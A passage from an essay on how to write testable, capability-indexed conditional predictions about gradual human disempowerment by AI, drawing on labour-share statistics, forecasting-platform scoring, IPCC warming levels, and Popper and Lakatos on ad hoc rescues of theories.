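Suppose a legislature is planning up to 2046, and that if the threshold reading is true, the effects always follow the milestone within the lag. At the start of 2027, the legislature gives the threshold reading a 30 percent probability and AI an 80 percent chance of reaching the milestone in time for the effects to appear by 2046. The risk from this source is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent. A decade then passes without the milestone. The probability of the threshold reading rises to 39 percent, as in the first table, but only ten years remain for AI to reach the milestone and for the effects to appear.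 If the chance of that is 40 percent, the risk falls to about 16 percent.

After a slow decade, the legislature would be justified in spending less on preparations for 2046, even though it had no new evidence against the mechanism. If it instead always planned twenty years ahead, the risk within that period might not fall at all. That would depend on whether the slow decade had also changed what the legislature expected from the next two decades.

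The same distinction applies when forecasts move the milestone earlier. Suppose someone gives the threshold reading a 30 percent probability, and the November forecasts lead them to raise the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2031 from 50 to 90 percent. Their estimate of the risk of disempowerment by 2036 rises from 15 to 27 percent, although the forecasts contain no new evidence about what happens to human influence after the milestone. Similarly, a deliberate slowdown in AI development would lower the risk by a fixed date by delaying the milestone. It might also weaken the mechanism itself by giving institutions time to prepare, but that is a separate effect and would need its own evidence.

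### Deciding in advance what "quiet" means

All these calculations assume people will agree on whether a decade was quiet. Figures from late 2026 show how easily they could disagree. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from production, in the third quarter. The share is on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

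Whether the decade still counts as quiet depends on the trend in labour's share of income. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the share stayed around 63 percent through the late twentieth century, began a sustained decline in the early 2000s, stabilised in the 2010s and fell again after the pandemic. The 63 percent figure comes from Bureau of Labor Statistics data and is higher than labour's share of gross domestic income because the two series measure different things. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labour's share in businesses outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

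A forecaster could take any of three periods as the baseline:

- Against the stable level of the late twentieth century, labour's share is already about ten points too low, and the next decade could not be quiet unless most of that fall reversed.
- Against the decline since 2000, which averages about 0.4 points a year, labour's share could fall to about 49 percent by 2036 and the decade would still be quiet.
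- Against the flat stretch of the 2010s, the same fall to 49 percent would be a clear departure.

The decline since 2000 seems the fairest baseline for a theory about AI, since most of it happened before modern AI existed. This baseline also favors critics the most, because a decade in which it continued at the old rate would count as quiet even if AI had become the main cause of the decline.

The business cycle also complicates the comparison. Liberty Street Economics shows that labour's share used to rise in recessions, fall in recoveries and rise again late in an expansion, although the late-expansion rise largely disappeared after 2000. A decade that ended in a recession could therefore look quieter than it was. Averaging the last few years would reduce this problem.

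The definition also has to specify which release of the statistics counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, then revised the figure to 2.4 percent in December. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so the revision moved growth from just below the long-run trend to just above it. Growth varies even more from one quarter to the next. GDP growth rose from an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter to 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

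Finally, forecasters have to decide how many indicators must leave their trend before a decade no longer counts as quiet. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of doing so by accident. If one departure is enough, the probability of a quiet decade without disempowerment is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, well below the 95 percent assumed in the first calculation. If it takes two, the probability is about 98 percent. The true figure is somewhat lower, because a slump can move several indicators together, so requiring two departures fits the assumed 95 percent fairly well.

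A definition for the United States could therefore call the decade from 2027 to 2036 quiet unless at least two of five named indicators differ from their trends by more than a stated margin, on average, over the last three years. For labour's share of nonfarm business output, the trend could be the decline since 2000 and the margin three percentage points, judged by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' final figures at the end of 2037. Labour's share would then count as a departure if it averaged less than about 46 percent from 2034 to 2036.

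Indicators for the state and culture are harder to choose. One for the state might be how often legislatures adopt policies that most voters support in surveys. Human influence over culture has no comparable long-running statistic, so data collection would have to start now for a review in 2036 to have an earlier trend to compare against.

### How each side could use the figures from 2026

Without such a definition, people on every side can fit the same figures into their view. Enrolment in computing courses is another useful indicator because it concerns the future supply of human skills. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science was more than 12 percent lower than in the previous autumn, while undergraduate enrolment overall rose by 0.6 percent, according to preliminary data in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

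| Figure | Someone who holds the incremental reading | Someone who holds the threshold reading | Someone who expects no disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation at 49.6% of gross domestic income | Workers are already losing their place in the economy | The decline is older than AI | The decline is older than AI |
| Productivity up 2.1% in a year | AI has replaced little work, so most of the loss is still to come | AI is far from the milestone | AI is raising output no faster than earlier technologies did |
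| Computer science enrolment down more than 12% | People have begun to stop investing in human skills | Early disinvestment, with most of the loss of influence still to come | Students are following the job market |

Proponents of the incremental view would most like to claim the first figure as evidence. Their critics can point to Liberty Street Economics, which finds that the fall in labour's share since the pandemic follows the pattern of earlier recessions, and that changes within industries again account for it. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who sees a shift in returns to capital between the years before and after the pandemic. The article also reports that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay. Even if AI did lower labour's share in 2026, it might have done so by raising the profits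 of companies that sell it, without the widespread replacement of workers that gradual disempowerment requires.

International Business Times adds that Americans are not necessarily earning less, but that profits are growing faster than pay. Someone tracking relative disempowerment would look for exactly this, but it would not count as absolute disempowerment.

Productivity is weak evidence of who has influence, but it helps show how much work AI has taken over, and so whether the milestone is near. A rise of 2.1 percent, or even 2.4, suggests that AI had not transformed the economy as a whole by late 2026. On the threshold reading, this helps explain why no effects are visible yet. It also counts against attributing the fall in workers' share mainly to AI taking over their work, because replacement on that scale should normally raise output per hour.

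The enrolment figure looks like the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues predict, in which people stop learning skills they expect AI to have. The fall had begun by autumn 2025, when the National Student Clearinghouse found declines at every level of study, up to 14 percent among graduate students, while total enrolment grew. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans, alongside uncertainty about AI, as possible explanations for this year's shifts between courses. The loan limits could help explain a fall among master's students but not the one among undergraduates.

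If fear of AI did drive students away from computer science, that would barely help decide between the incremental and threshold readings, because people who hold either one could have expected it. It would also be weak evidence against the view that there will be no disempowerment, since the students might have just as much influence in other subjects. The enrollment figure would be more informative if proponents predicted now that fewer people will train for most of the occupations exposed to AI, and that the numbers will stay low even when hiring in those occupations recovers.

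## How to write a conditional prediction that can fail

People can fit the same figures into opposite views because few have made a prediction precise enough to fail. A prediction tied to AI capability has an additional way to avoid failing, since AI may never reach the milestone. It therefore has to specify how it will be judged in that case, and what would count as failure if AI does reach the milestone.

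### Why an unmet condition should earn nothing

In elementary logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequence is false. Logicians call this the material conditional. Take the statement "if AI reaches the 'rapid' level by 2030, robots will preside over every court in 2031". Read as a material conditional, it is true in every future where AI falls short of that level. With M for the milestone and E for the effect, its probability is

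P(not M or E) = 1 − P(M) × P(not E given M).

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave M a 14 percent chance on average. Someone who agrees with them, and who gives the robot judges a 1 percent chance even if M happens, would have to give the statement an 86 percent chance of being true (1 − 0.14 × 0.99) and would get credit for predicting something they consider almost impossible.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed a better reading in the 1930s, which treats a conditional prediction as a bet that both sides call off if the condition fails. Imagine a ticket that costs x dollars. It pays $100 if AI reaches the milestone and the effect follows, and nothing if AI reaches the milestone and the effect does not follow. If AI never reaches the milestone, the buyer gets the x dollars back. The price is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

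(100 − x) × P(M and E) = x × P(M and not E).

Solving for x gives 100 × P(M and E) / P(M), which is 100 × P(E given M). The ticket for the robot judges is worth $1.

The ticket's fair price does not depend on how likely the milestone is, so people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can still bet on its effects. For example, the two forecasters who published the same dated forecast of 10 percent disagreed about how likely the effect is once AI reaches the milestone. The first put it at 50 percent and the second at 12.5 percent. They would have no reason to bet against each other on the dated forecast, but the first values the ticket at $50 and the second at $12.50, so the first would gladly buy it from the second for $30.

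### The parts of a testable prediction

A capability-indexed prediction needs seven parts before anyone can score it.

- A milestone, with the score or level that counts and the organisation that publishes it. The measure has to be independent of the predicted effect.
- The longest lag, which fixes the day of judgement once AI reaches the milestone.
- An observable, meaning one named statistic or survey question.
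- The size and direction of the change, and the baseline for measuring it.
- The probability that the proponent gives to the change.
- The probability that a named rival view gives to it.
- A short list of events that void the prediction.

When people write conditional predictions, they most often leave out the probability that the rival view gives. If both sides give the change a 60 percent chance, the result can't favour either of them. The survey by Karger and colleagues can help find observables on which views differ, because it asked for forecasts of the same quantities at several levels of AI progress. The median economist expects average life satisfaction in the US in 2050 to be 6.7 out of 10 if AI progress is slow and 6.5 if it is rapid, which is too small a difference to test anything. The forecasts for labour's share of output differ more, at 52 percent if progress is slow and 45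 percent if it is rapid.

Those forecasts also help to choose how large a change to predict. The median economist thinks that if AI progress is rapid, labour's share has about an even chance of being below 45 percent in 2050. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment would have to predict a larger or faster fall to distinguish their view from mainstream economics.

The direction of a predicted change can be harder to choose than its size. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud recalled suggesting the rate of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator, since a steep fall might mean that people had become too isolated to meet. Better public health would also lower the rate, so a fall would not distinguish disempowerment from good medicine.

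The list of events that void the prediction should be short, and each event should be independent of the theory. For example, the prediction could be void if a statistical agency stops publishing the data series. A clause that voids it "if adoption is slower than expected" would let the proponent cancel the prediction in most cases where it was about to fail.

### Three illustrations

Kulveit and colleagues suggest metrics for tracking human influence. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP alongside labour's, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose measuring the proportion of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the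 role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and how effectively democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Many of these metrics measure how much AI does, which doesn't show how much people can still decide. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that such metrics do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may just be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing people who use AI in each field. Another remedy is to use metrics of AI activity as milestones and keep labour's share of income and the effectiveness of democracy as observables.

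The three predictions below are invented. Their thresholds and probabilities only illustrate the form.

| | Labour income | State spending on citizens | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI agent completes 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to the satisfaction of human reviewers, for less than the freelancers charged | Taxes on labour bring in less than 25% of an EU country's tax revenue for two years running, according to the European Commission | AI makes more than half of a yearly sample of 1,000 widely watched videos, according to a panel that traces their origin |
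| Longest lag | 8 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| Observable | Labour's share of US nonfarm business output, averaged over the last three years of the lag | Government spending on health, education and social protection as a share of GDP | Share of adults who say, a week later, that they wish they had spent less time on what they watched |
| Change since the milestone | Falls by at least 8 percentage points | Falls by at least a fifth | Rises by at least 10 percentage points |
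| Proponent's probability | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Rival's probability | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Void if | The Bureau of Labor Statistics ends the series | Cuts in tax rates explain most of the fall in labour taxes | The panel cannot trace more than a fifth of the sample |

The labour prediction would fail if labour's share fell by four points, even though that would be a notable decline. If the trend since 2000 continued, the share would fall by about three points in eight years even without AI. The median economist's forecasts under rapid progress, 52 percent in 2030 and 45 percent in 2050, also imply a fall of about three points in eight years. The prediction would also fail if labour's share fell by ten points but only in the twelfth year. A proponent who thinks adoption could take that long should specify a longer lag and accept that the prediction will be tested later.

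Because this milestone measures what AI can do and not how much employers use it, the prediction also fails if employers don't adopt AI.

The prediction about state spending follows from the argument that governments look after people because they need people's work and taxes. It would clearly fail if voters who had lost their jobs won more generous benefits and spending rose, for example from 30 to 40 percent of GDP. Because the two views disagree about the direction of change, this is a sharper test than one where they disagree only about its size.

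Some proponents should refuse to sign this prediction. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would make people dependent on the state and give it economic leverage over them, so spending might rise while people's influence fell. Duvenaud likewise expects a comfortable period before any scarcity. People who hold these views need another observable, such as how often changes in public opinion lead to changes in the law. Moon and Boudreaux (*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, 2026) recommend tracking the human share of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. This measure would suit these proponents better because it tracks control directly, but somebody would have to collect the data.

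Even if the prediction came true, citizens could be better off than before. If GDP doubled while spending on each citizen rose by half, spending as a share of GDP would fall by a quarter. That result would support only relative disempowerment. A prediction of absolute disempowerment would use spending per person after inflation.

The cultural prediction starts from Duvenaud's example of short videos that viewers regret watching and producers know are clickbait. If AI makes culture serve people less well, regret should rise as AI produces more of what they watch. The prediction fails if regret stays level or falls, as it should if AI gives viewers more of what they want.

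Respondents answer a week later because their first reactions are a poor guide. In its research on conversations with AI assistants, Anthropic found that users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly when they appear to have acted on what the assistant told them. If culture changed what people wanted, the survey would still miss it, because they would have no regrets. A proponent who expects this has to say so before the results arrive, and then cannot use the survey to test the prediction. The survey would also have to begin before the milestone to provide a baseline.

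Once the lag has passed, the two sides can be compared using the Brier score, a standard penalty equal to (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not. If labour's share fell as predicted, the proponent's penalty would be 0.16 and the rival's 0.90. If it did not fall, the penalties would be 0.36 and 0.0025. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60 percent gets the lowest expected penalty by stating 60 percent, and so has no incentive to exaggerate. If AI never reached the milestone, neither side would get a score.

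### How forecasters already use conditions

Kulveit and colleagues recommend conditional prediction markets to help people anticipate and avoid problems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people compete for accuracy without staking money, has offered a simple version since 2023. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains that forecasters answer the same question twice, once assuming that a condition comes true and once assuming that it does not. Metaculus scores only the answer whose assumption came true, following de Finetti's rule.

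Scoring a pair of conditional forecasts does not test the difference between them. In a contest that Metaculus ran with the investment firm Bridgewater, about 1,400 people forecast where the S&P 500 share index would close on 13 March 2026, depending on whether the US had gained fewer than 100,000 jobs between December and February. They expected 6,968 if it had and 7,001 if it had not, which implied that weak job growth would go with an index 33 points lower. Job growth did fall short, so Metaculus scored the first forecast against the actual close of 6,632 and annulled the other. Nobody can check the 33-point difference, because only one of the two futures happened, and the error in the scored forecast was about ten times as large.

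The condition can also be a lack of AI progress. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* predict how US employment will change from its 2025 level, both in general and on the assumption that AI stays at roughly its 2026 abilities. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast for 2035 was a fall of 2.2 percent in general and a rise of 0.7 percent if AI stagnates. The gap of 2.9 points is a rough estimate of the effect of further AI progress on employment. It is rough partly because 61 people answered the general question and only 48 answered the conditional one.

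The stagnation question is a limited test for two reasons. If AI keeps improving, Metaculus would have to annul the question, and nobody could score the forecast of what would have happened otherwise. AI use could also grow while abilities stagnate. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* lists among its factors the possibility that models no better than those of 2026 become cheap enough to run for hours. On the incremental reading, people could then keep losing influence.

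In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to narrow this gap. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

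The institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024) used interviews with 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong track records to produce 75 questions whose answers should shift beliefs about extinction from AI. Eight such forecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. The average question due by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

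One question from that study is about "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030. Public forecasts of it are sparse and differ widely. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* shows 34 percent, while 16 forecasters at Metaculus gave a median of 7.9 percent. The figures may date from different times, but neither is reliable enough to use as the rival's probability in a test.

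The survey by Karger and colleagues is closer to what a test of gradual disempowerment needs. The table gives the median economist's forecasts for labour's share of US output, which was about 55.5 percent in 2025.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Labour's share in 2030 | Labour's share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 55% | 52% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 54% | 50% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 52% | 45% |
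| Everything considered | | 54.3% | 50% |

Weighting the three forecasts for 2050 by their probabilities gives 50.1 percent, almost exactly the economists' overall forecast. This is only a rough check of consistency, because medians need not average out this way. Karger and colleagues ran stricter checks on each person's answers and asked people whose answers conflicted to revise them.

Karger and colleagues paid the economists they surveyed by the hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, so nobody lost money for a wrong forecast. They also asked which level of progress a panel of experts would choose as the best match for AI in 2030, so the milestone depends on the panel's judgement. They compare their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers every month for three years. Repeated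 surveys like these would show whether people changed their conditional forecasts as AI approached a milestone.

### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

The hypothesis may eventually have its own forecasting questions. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus and co-wrote the 2025 paper, was working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Its concrete questions would let experts and skilled forecasters record their disagreement without having to write a paper or appear on a podcast. The index does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. *Tracking AI Influence*, an independent website, already collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, but this does not commit anyone to a prediction.

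Duvenaud explained that the index is hard to build because its designers must define a group's wishes and be able to tell when the group has no power to fulfil them. Many measures also change meaning when groups press to redefine their terms. If the measure were whether humans received more than 10 percent of GDP, hybrids of humans and AI might campaign to count as human, and the figure could stay high while the people it was meant to protect received little. Good treatment can also be misleading evidence. Duvenaud compared people to a turkey whose farmer feeds it every day before slaughtering it.

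Metaculus has already built something similar for a related subject. Its US Democracy Threat Index is made up of forecasting questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* presents it as an alternative to indices based on expert opinion. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, sorts the questions by democratic principle. For example, under the principle that losing politicians concede, one question is whether at least two losing major-party candidates in competitive races for governor or senator will refuse to concede.

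A disempowerment index could break down human influence in the same way. To test a capability-indexed theory, forecasters would have to answer each question twice, once assuming that AI reaches a milestone and once assuming that it does not. Otherwise, the index might rise only because forecasters expected AI to advance faster.

### What climate science does with warming levels

Climate scientists have long tied predictions to a level of warming instead of a date. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC looked at the kind of extreme heat over land that came once in ten years, on average, in the late nineteenth century. It estimated that such heat would come about four times in ten years at 1.5°C of global warming and between five and six times at 2°C. Those estimates apply no matter when the world reaches those levels.

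The IPCC dates a warming level, such as 2°C, to the midpoint of the first 20-year period whose average global temperature exceeds the 1850 to 1900 average by more than that amount. Its central estimate for 2°C was the early 2050s with intermediate emissions and the early 2040s with very high emissions. With low emissions, the world would not reach 2°C this century.

Averaging over twenty years stops a single hot year from triggering the milestone. The year 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than the baseline, but that did not mean the world had reached the 1.5°C level. Averaging also delays confirmation, because scientists need about ten years of measurements after the crossing unless they fill the gap with forecasts. An AI milestone needs similar protection against one lucky score, and the tax milestone above provides it by requiring two consecutive years. Twenty years would be far too long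 for a technology that changes this fast, but an AI milestone could require two or three systems in a row to reach the score.

Stating climate predictions by warming level lets scientists who disagree about how strongly emissions heat the planet still agree on what 2°C of warming would do. These predictions also remain useful when governments change their emissions plans. Capability-indexed predictions offer the same advantages if people can agree on how to measure capability.

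The method fails for sea level, which depends on the path to a given temperature as well as on the temperature. When warming reaches 2°C, the sea will have risen less if the year is 2041 than if it is 2052, because water and ice will have had less time to respond. The IPCC therefore projects sea level by year for each emissions path. It also estimates that the sea will rise 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5°C, and 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2°C.

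Gradual disempowerment probably also depends on how quickly automation happens. In the economic models, wages fall at an earlier stage of automation if it comes suddenly. Slow automation gives legislatures more time to act, but it also gives human skills more time to fade. A forecaster could write two predictions with different lags for the same milestone, one for a rise in AI's score on the Remote Labor Index from 50 to 90 percent within two years and one for a slower rise.

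### Scoring something in the meantime

Voiding a conditional prediction when its milestone isn't reached prevents unearned credit, but it also means a forecaster could publish dozens of predictions tied to distant milestones and never be wrong. Forecasters can fix this by pairing each conditional prediction with a forecast that its milestone will be reached by a specific date.

In the labour example, the proponent might give a 70 percent chance that AI will complete 90 percent of the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2029, and an 85 percent chance that it will complete 60 percent by the end of 2027. Critics could score both forecasts long before the effect was due. A forecaster who gave the milestone a 2 percent chance of arriving in the next 20 years would be conceding that the prediction that depends on it would probably never be tested.

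Stating both probabilities also makes contradictions easier to find. If the proponent gives a 70 percent chance of the milestone by the end of 2029 and a 60 percent chance of the effect within eight years of it, they must give at least a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of a fall of that size by the end of 2037. Someone who gave that fall only 20 percent when asked directly would have to change one of the three numbers.

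The dated forecast and the conditional prediction need separate scores. A good record of predicting AI progress is a reason to trust someone's forecasts of AI progress, but it is little evidence about whether human influence will decline. If AI doesn't reach the milestone in 2029, the dated forecast scores worse, while the conditional prediction remains open.

Organisers can also reward forecasters during a long wait. *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, that project's prize announcement, sets aside $7,500 for accuracy and $2,500 for how the forecasts stand on the dates when Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists and the public. Comparing forecasters with experts shows where they disagree before the outcome is known. But agreeing with experts doesn't make a forecast right, so most of the prize money should depend on outcomes, as it does in that project.

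### Limits that wording can't remove

Even well-written conditional predictions can take a lifetime to judge. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 percent. The question is due to be settled in June 2101, so few of its 241 forecasters can expect to learn their scores. The invented predictions above use lags of five to ten years to avoid this problem, but that means they can't test claims about what happens a century after AI takes over most work.

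There will also be few cases to test. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that evaluating forecasters takes large numbers of varied and difficult questions. Suppose critics suspect that a proponent's 60 percent predictions come true only 40 percent of the time. After n independent predictions, the typical sampling error in the success rate is about 0.49/√n, so it takes about 24 predictions for a gap of 20 points to be twice that error. The labour example provides one prediction. The spending example could provide up to 27, one for each EU country, but these countries share a market and many of their laws, so their results would be much less informative than 27 independent ones.

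To get more cases from the past, Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others to train language models only on text written before a cut-off such as 1930. The researchers could ask such a model about 1940, improve their method by comparing the answers with what happened, and then use it with a current model to forecast 2035. Later text keeps getting into the training data, and the questions can give away the answers. Duvenaud remarked that if a visitor from the future asked about Lithuania invading Canada, the question alone would make the invasion seem more likely. A method that works on the 1930s may also fail in a period of faster change.

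A conditional prediction can come true even if the milestone did not cause the effect. Karger and colleagues caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too. For example, a country that automates its ministries early might already have had a government that ignored its citizens. Comparing changes within countries before and after the milestone would help, but could not rule out every common cause.

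Finally, people may act on a prediction and so prevent it from coming true. If a legislature reads that labour's share will collapse and taxes AI to support wages, the collapse may not happen. Listing such policies as voiding events would stop the prediction from testing one of the theory's main claims. Kulveit and colleagues argue that measures to limit AI's influence will mostly be stopgaps, because companies will have strong incentives to get around them and countries that hold back will fall behind. A law that kept labour's share stable for a decade after the milestone would be evidence against that claim, at least for the economy, so the prediction should then count as failed.

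A proponent who thinks policy could work can instead make two predictions, one for countries that pass a named kind of law before the milestone and one for countries that do not. These forecasts would be the most useful to a legislature, because it could compare the two predictions before deciding whether to pass the law. Duvenaud thinks the market will supply too few forecasts of a policy's effects because they are a public good.

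## When an auxiliary hypothesis is legitimate and when it is ad hoc

When a prediction fails, its proponent can keep the theory and blame something else, however carefully the prediction was worded. A doctor whose treatment does not work may suspect that the patient never took it, and an economist whose forecast of food prices was too high may point to an unusually good harvest. Such explanations are often correct. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to distinguish legitimate explanations from excuses, mostly using examples from astronomy and Marxism.

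### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the basic difficulty in the early twentieth century. Physical theories rarely predict anything observable by themselves. To work out where a planet will appear, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, their masses, and some optics to interpret what the telescope shows. Everything on this list except Newton's laws is an auxiliary hypothesis. If T is the theory, A the auxiliary hypotheses and O the predicted observation, a failed prediction has this form:

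- If T and A are both true, O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- Therefore T is false, or A is false, or both are.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2019) quotes Duhem's conclusion that a physicist always tests a whole group of hypotheses and learns from a failed test only that at least one of them needs changing. In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point from physics to all beliefs, including those about history and even mathematics. In his version, people could keep any belief if they were willing to change enough of their others.

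A rescue can be logically possible without being reasonable. A driver whose fuel gauge reads empty can keep believing the tank is full by supposing the gauge is broken. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else the driver knows about the gauge.

### Neptune and Vulcan

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it did not move quite as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Each independently calculated an orbit for the planet that would explain the irregularities. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

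Le Verrier then tried the same method on Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts from the known planets, and Le Verrier proposed that another unknown planet, Vulcan, was causing this. Many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Le Verrier still believed in it when he died. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, so this time the error was in Newton's theory.

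Le Verrier proposed each hypothesis to save Newton's theory from a failed prediction. Both were ad hoc at first because they had little other support, but they implied roughly where astronomers should look. The Neptune hypothesis stopped being ad hoc when astronomers observed the planet in 1846, while Vulcan became harder to defend with each search that failed to confirm it. Because the reasoning had the same form in both cases, astronomers could distinguish the good rescue from the bad one only by searching for the planets.

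Some hypotheses added to rescue a theory give researchers less to test. In the late nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley could not detect the effect that the Earth's motion through it should have had. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that the ether also had electrical effects of exactly the size needed to hide the motion. Gershman reports that the philosopher Karl Popper called this unsatisfactory because it only restored the theory's agreement with the experiment. Physicists eventually abandoned the ether.

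### Popper's case for conditional predictions

Popper also argued that social scientists should predict what follows from stated conditions and give up forecasting the course of history. He was arguing against historicism, the doctrine that history has a plot and that social science should discover how it continues. A historicist might reason that because astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead, a good enough social scientist could have predicted the French Revolution in 1780. Popper answered this argument in a 1948 address, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962).

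Popper pointed out that ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can predict that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can predict that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal trade. Someone who knows that the conditions hold can make the prediction unconditionally. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict that the patient will develop a rash.

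To derive a long-term prophecy in this way, a forecaster would need to know that the right conditions will still hold decades later. Popper thought this possible only in systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system qualifies because immense empty space protects it from outside disturbance and its movements repeat. The life cycles of plants and animals nearly qualify, since species evolve slowly enough for biologists to ignore the change. Popper thought modern society does not qualify because the most striking developments in history do not repeat. This is partly because scientific discoveries keep creating situations nobody has faced before. He did allow that new religions and tyrannies arise in somewhat repetitive ways.

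*The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which the blog Farnam Street excerpts, applies the same reasoning to trends. A trend with a known explanation lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and those conditions can change. In the preface, Popper added the more general argument that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because predicting a discovery in detail would amount to making it.

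This argument rules out less than it seems to. Statisticians can forecast fairly accurately how many 70-year-olds a country will have in twenty years, because those people are already 50, even though society is neither isolated nor stationary. The forecast assumes that no war or epidemic kills many of them, so Popper could reply that it is a conditional prediction whose condition usually holds.

On Popper's view, social science should make conditional predictions, and a date without conditions is closer to prophecy. But adding a condition does not by itself make a prediction testable. If an economist predicts a black market unless punishment is effective, and no black market appears, the economist can reply that punishment must have been effective. Without separate evidence about punishment, the prediction can never fail.

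### Popper's charge against the Marxists

Popper thought that something like this had happened to Marxism. In *Science* (1957), he recalls Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler found confirmation of their theories everywhere. When Popper described a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory, Adler explained the case at once without having seen the child. Popper came to regard this ability to explain everything as a weakness. A follower of Adler could say that a man who drowned a child and a man who died trying to save the child were both overcoming feelings of inferiority, the first by proving that he dared to commit a crime and the second by proving that he dared to attempt a rescue.

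By comparison, Einstein's theory of gravitation made the risky prediction that starlight passing close to the sun would bend. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and Popper held that finding no bending would have refuted the theory.

Popper distinguished Marxism from psychoanalysis because some of Marx's predictions were testable when he made them, and events proved them wrong. For example, Popper reports that Marx expected the change from capitalism to socialism to be much shorter and less violent than the industrial revolution. Marx's followers responded by reinterpreting both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper thought dialectic, the Marxist account of how history develops through contradictions, was vague enough to fit any outcome. He conceded that people can always save a theory by such reinterpretation, but held that doing so lowers or destroys its scientific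 status.

If Popper is right, whether a theory is testable depends partly on how its supporters treat it. They can make a testable theory untestable without deciding to.

### Progressive and degenerating changes

Popper wanted supporters of a theory to specify in advance what would make them give it up. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this standard would condemn good science as well. In a 1973 radio lecture that opens *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he remarks that scientists have thick skins and do not drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. Lakatos suspected that some Newtonians would have been as baffled by Popper's demand as some Marxists were.

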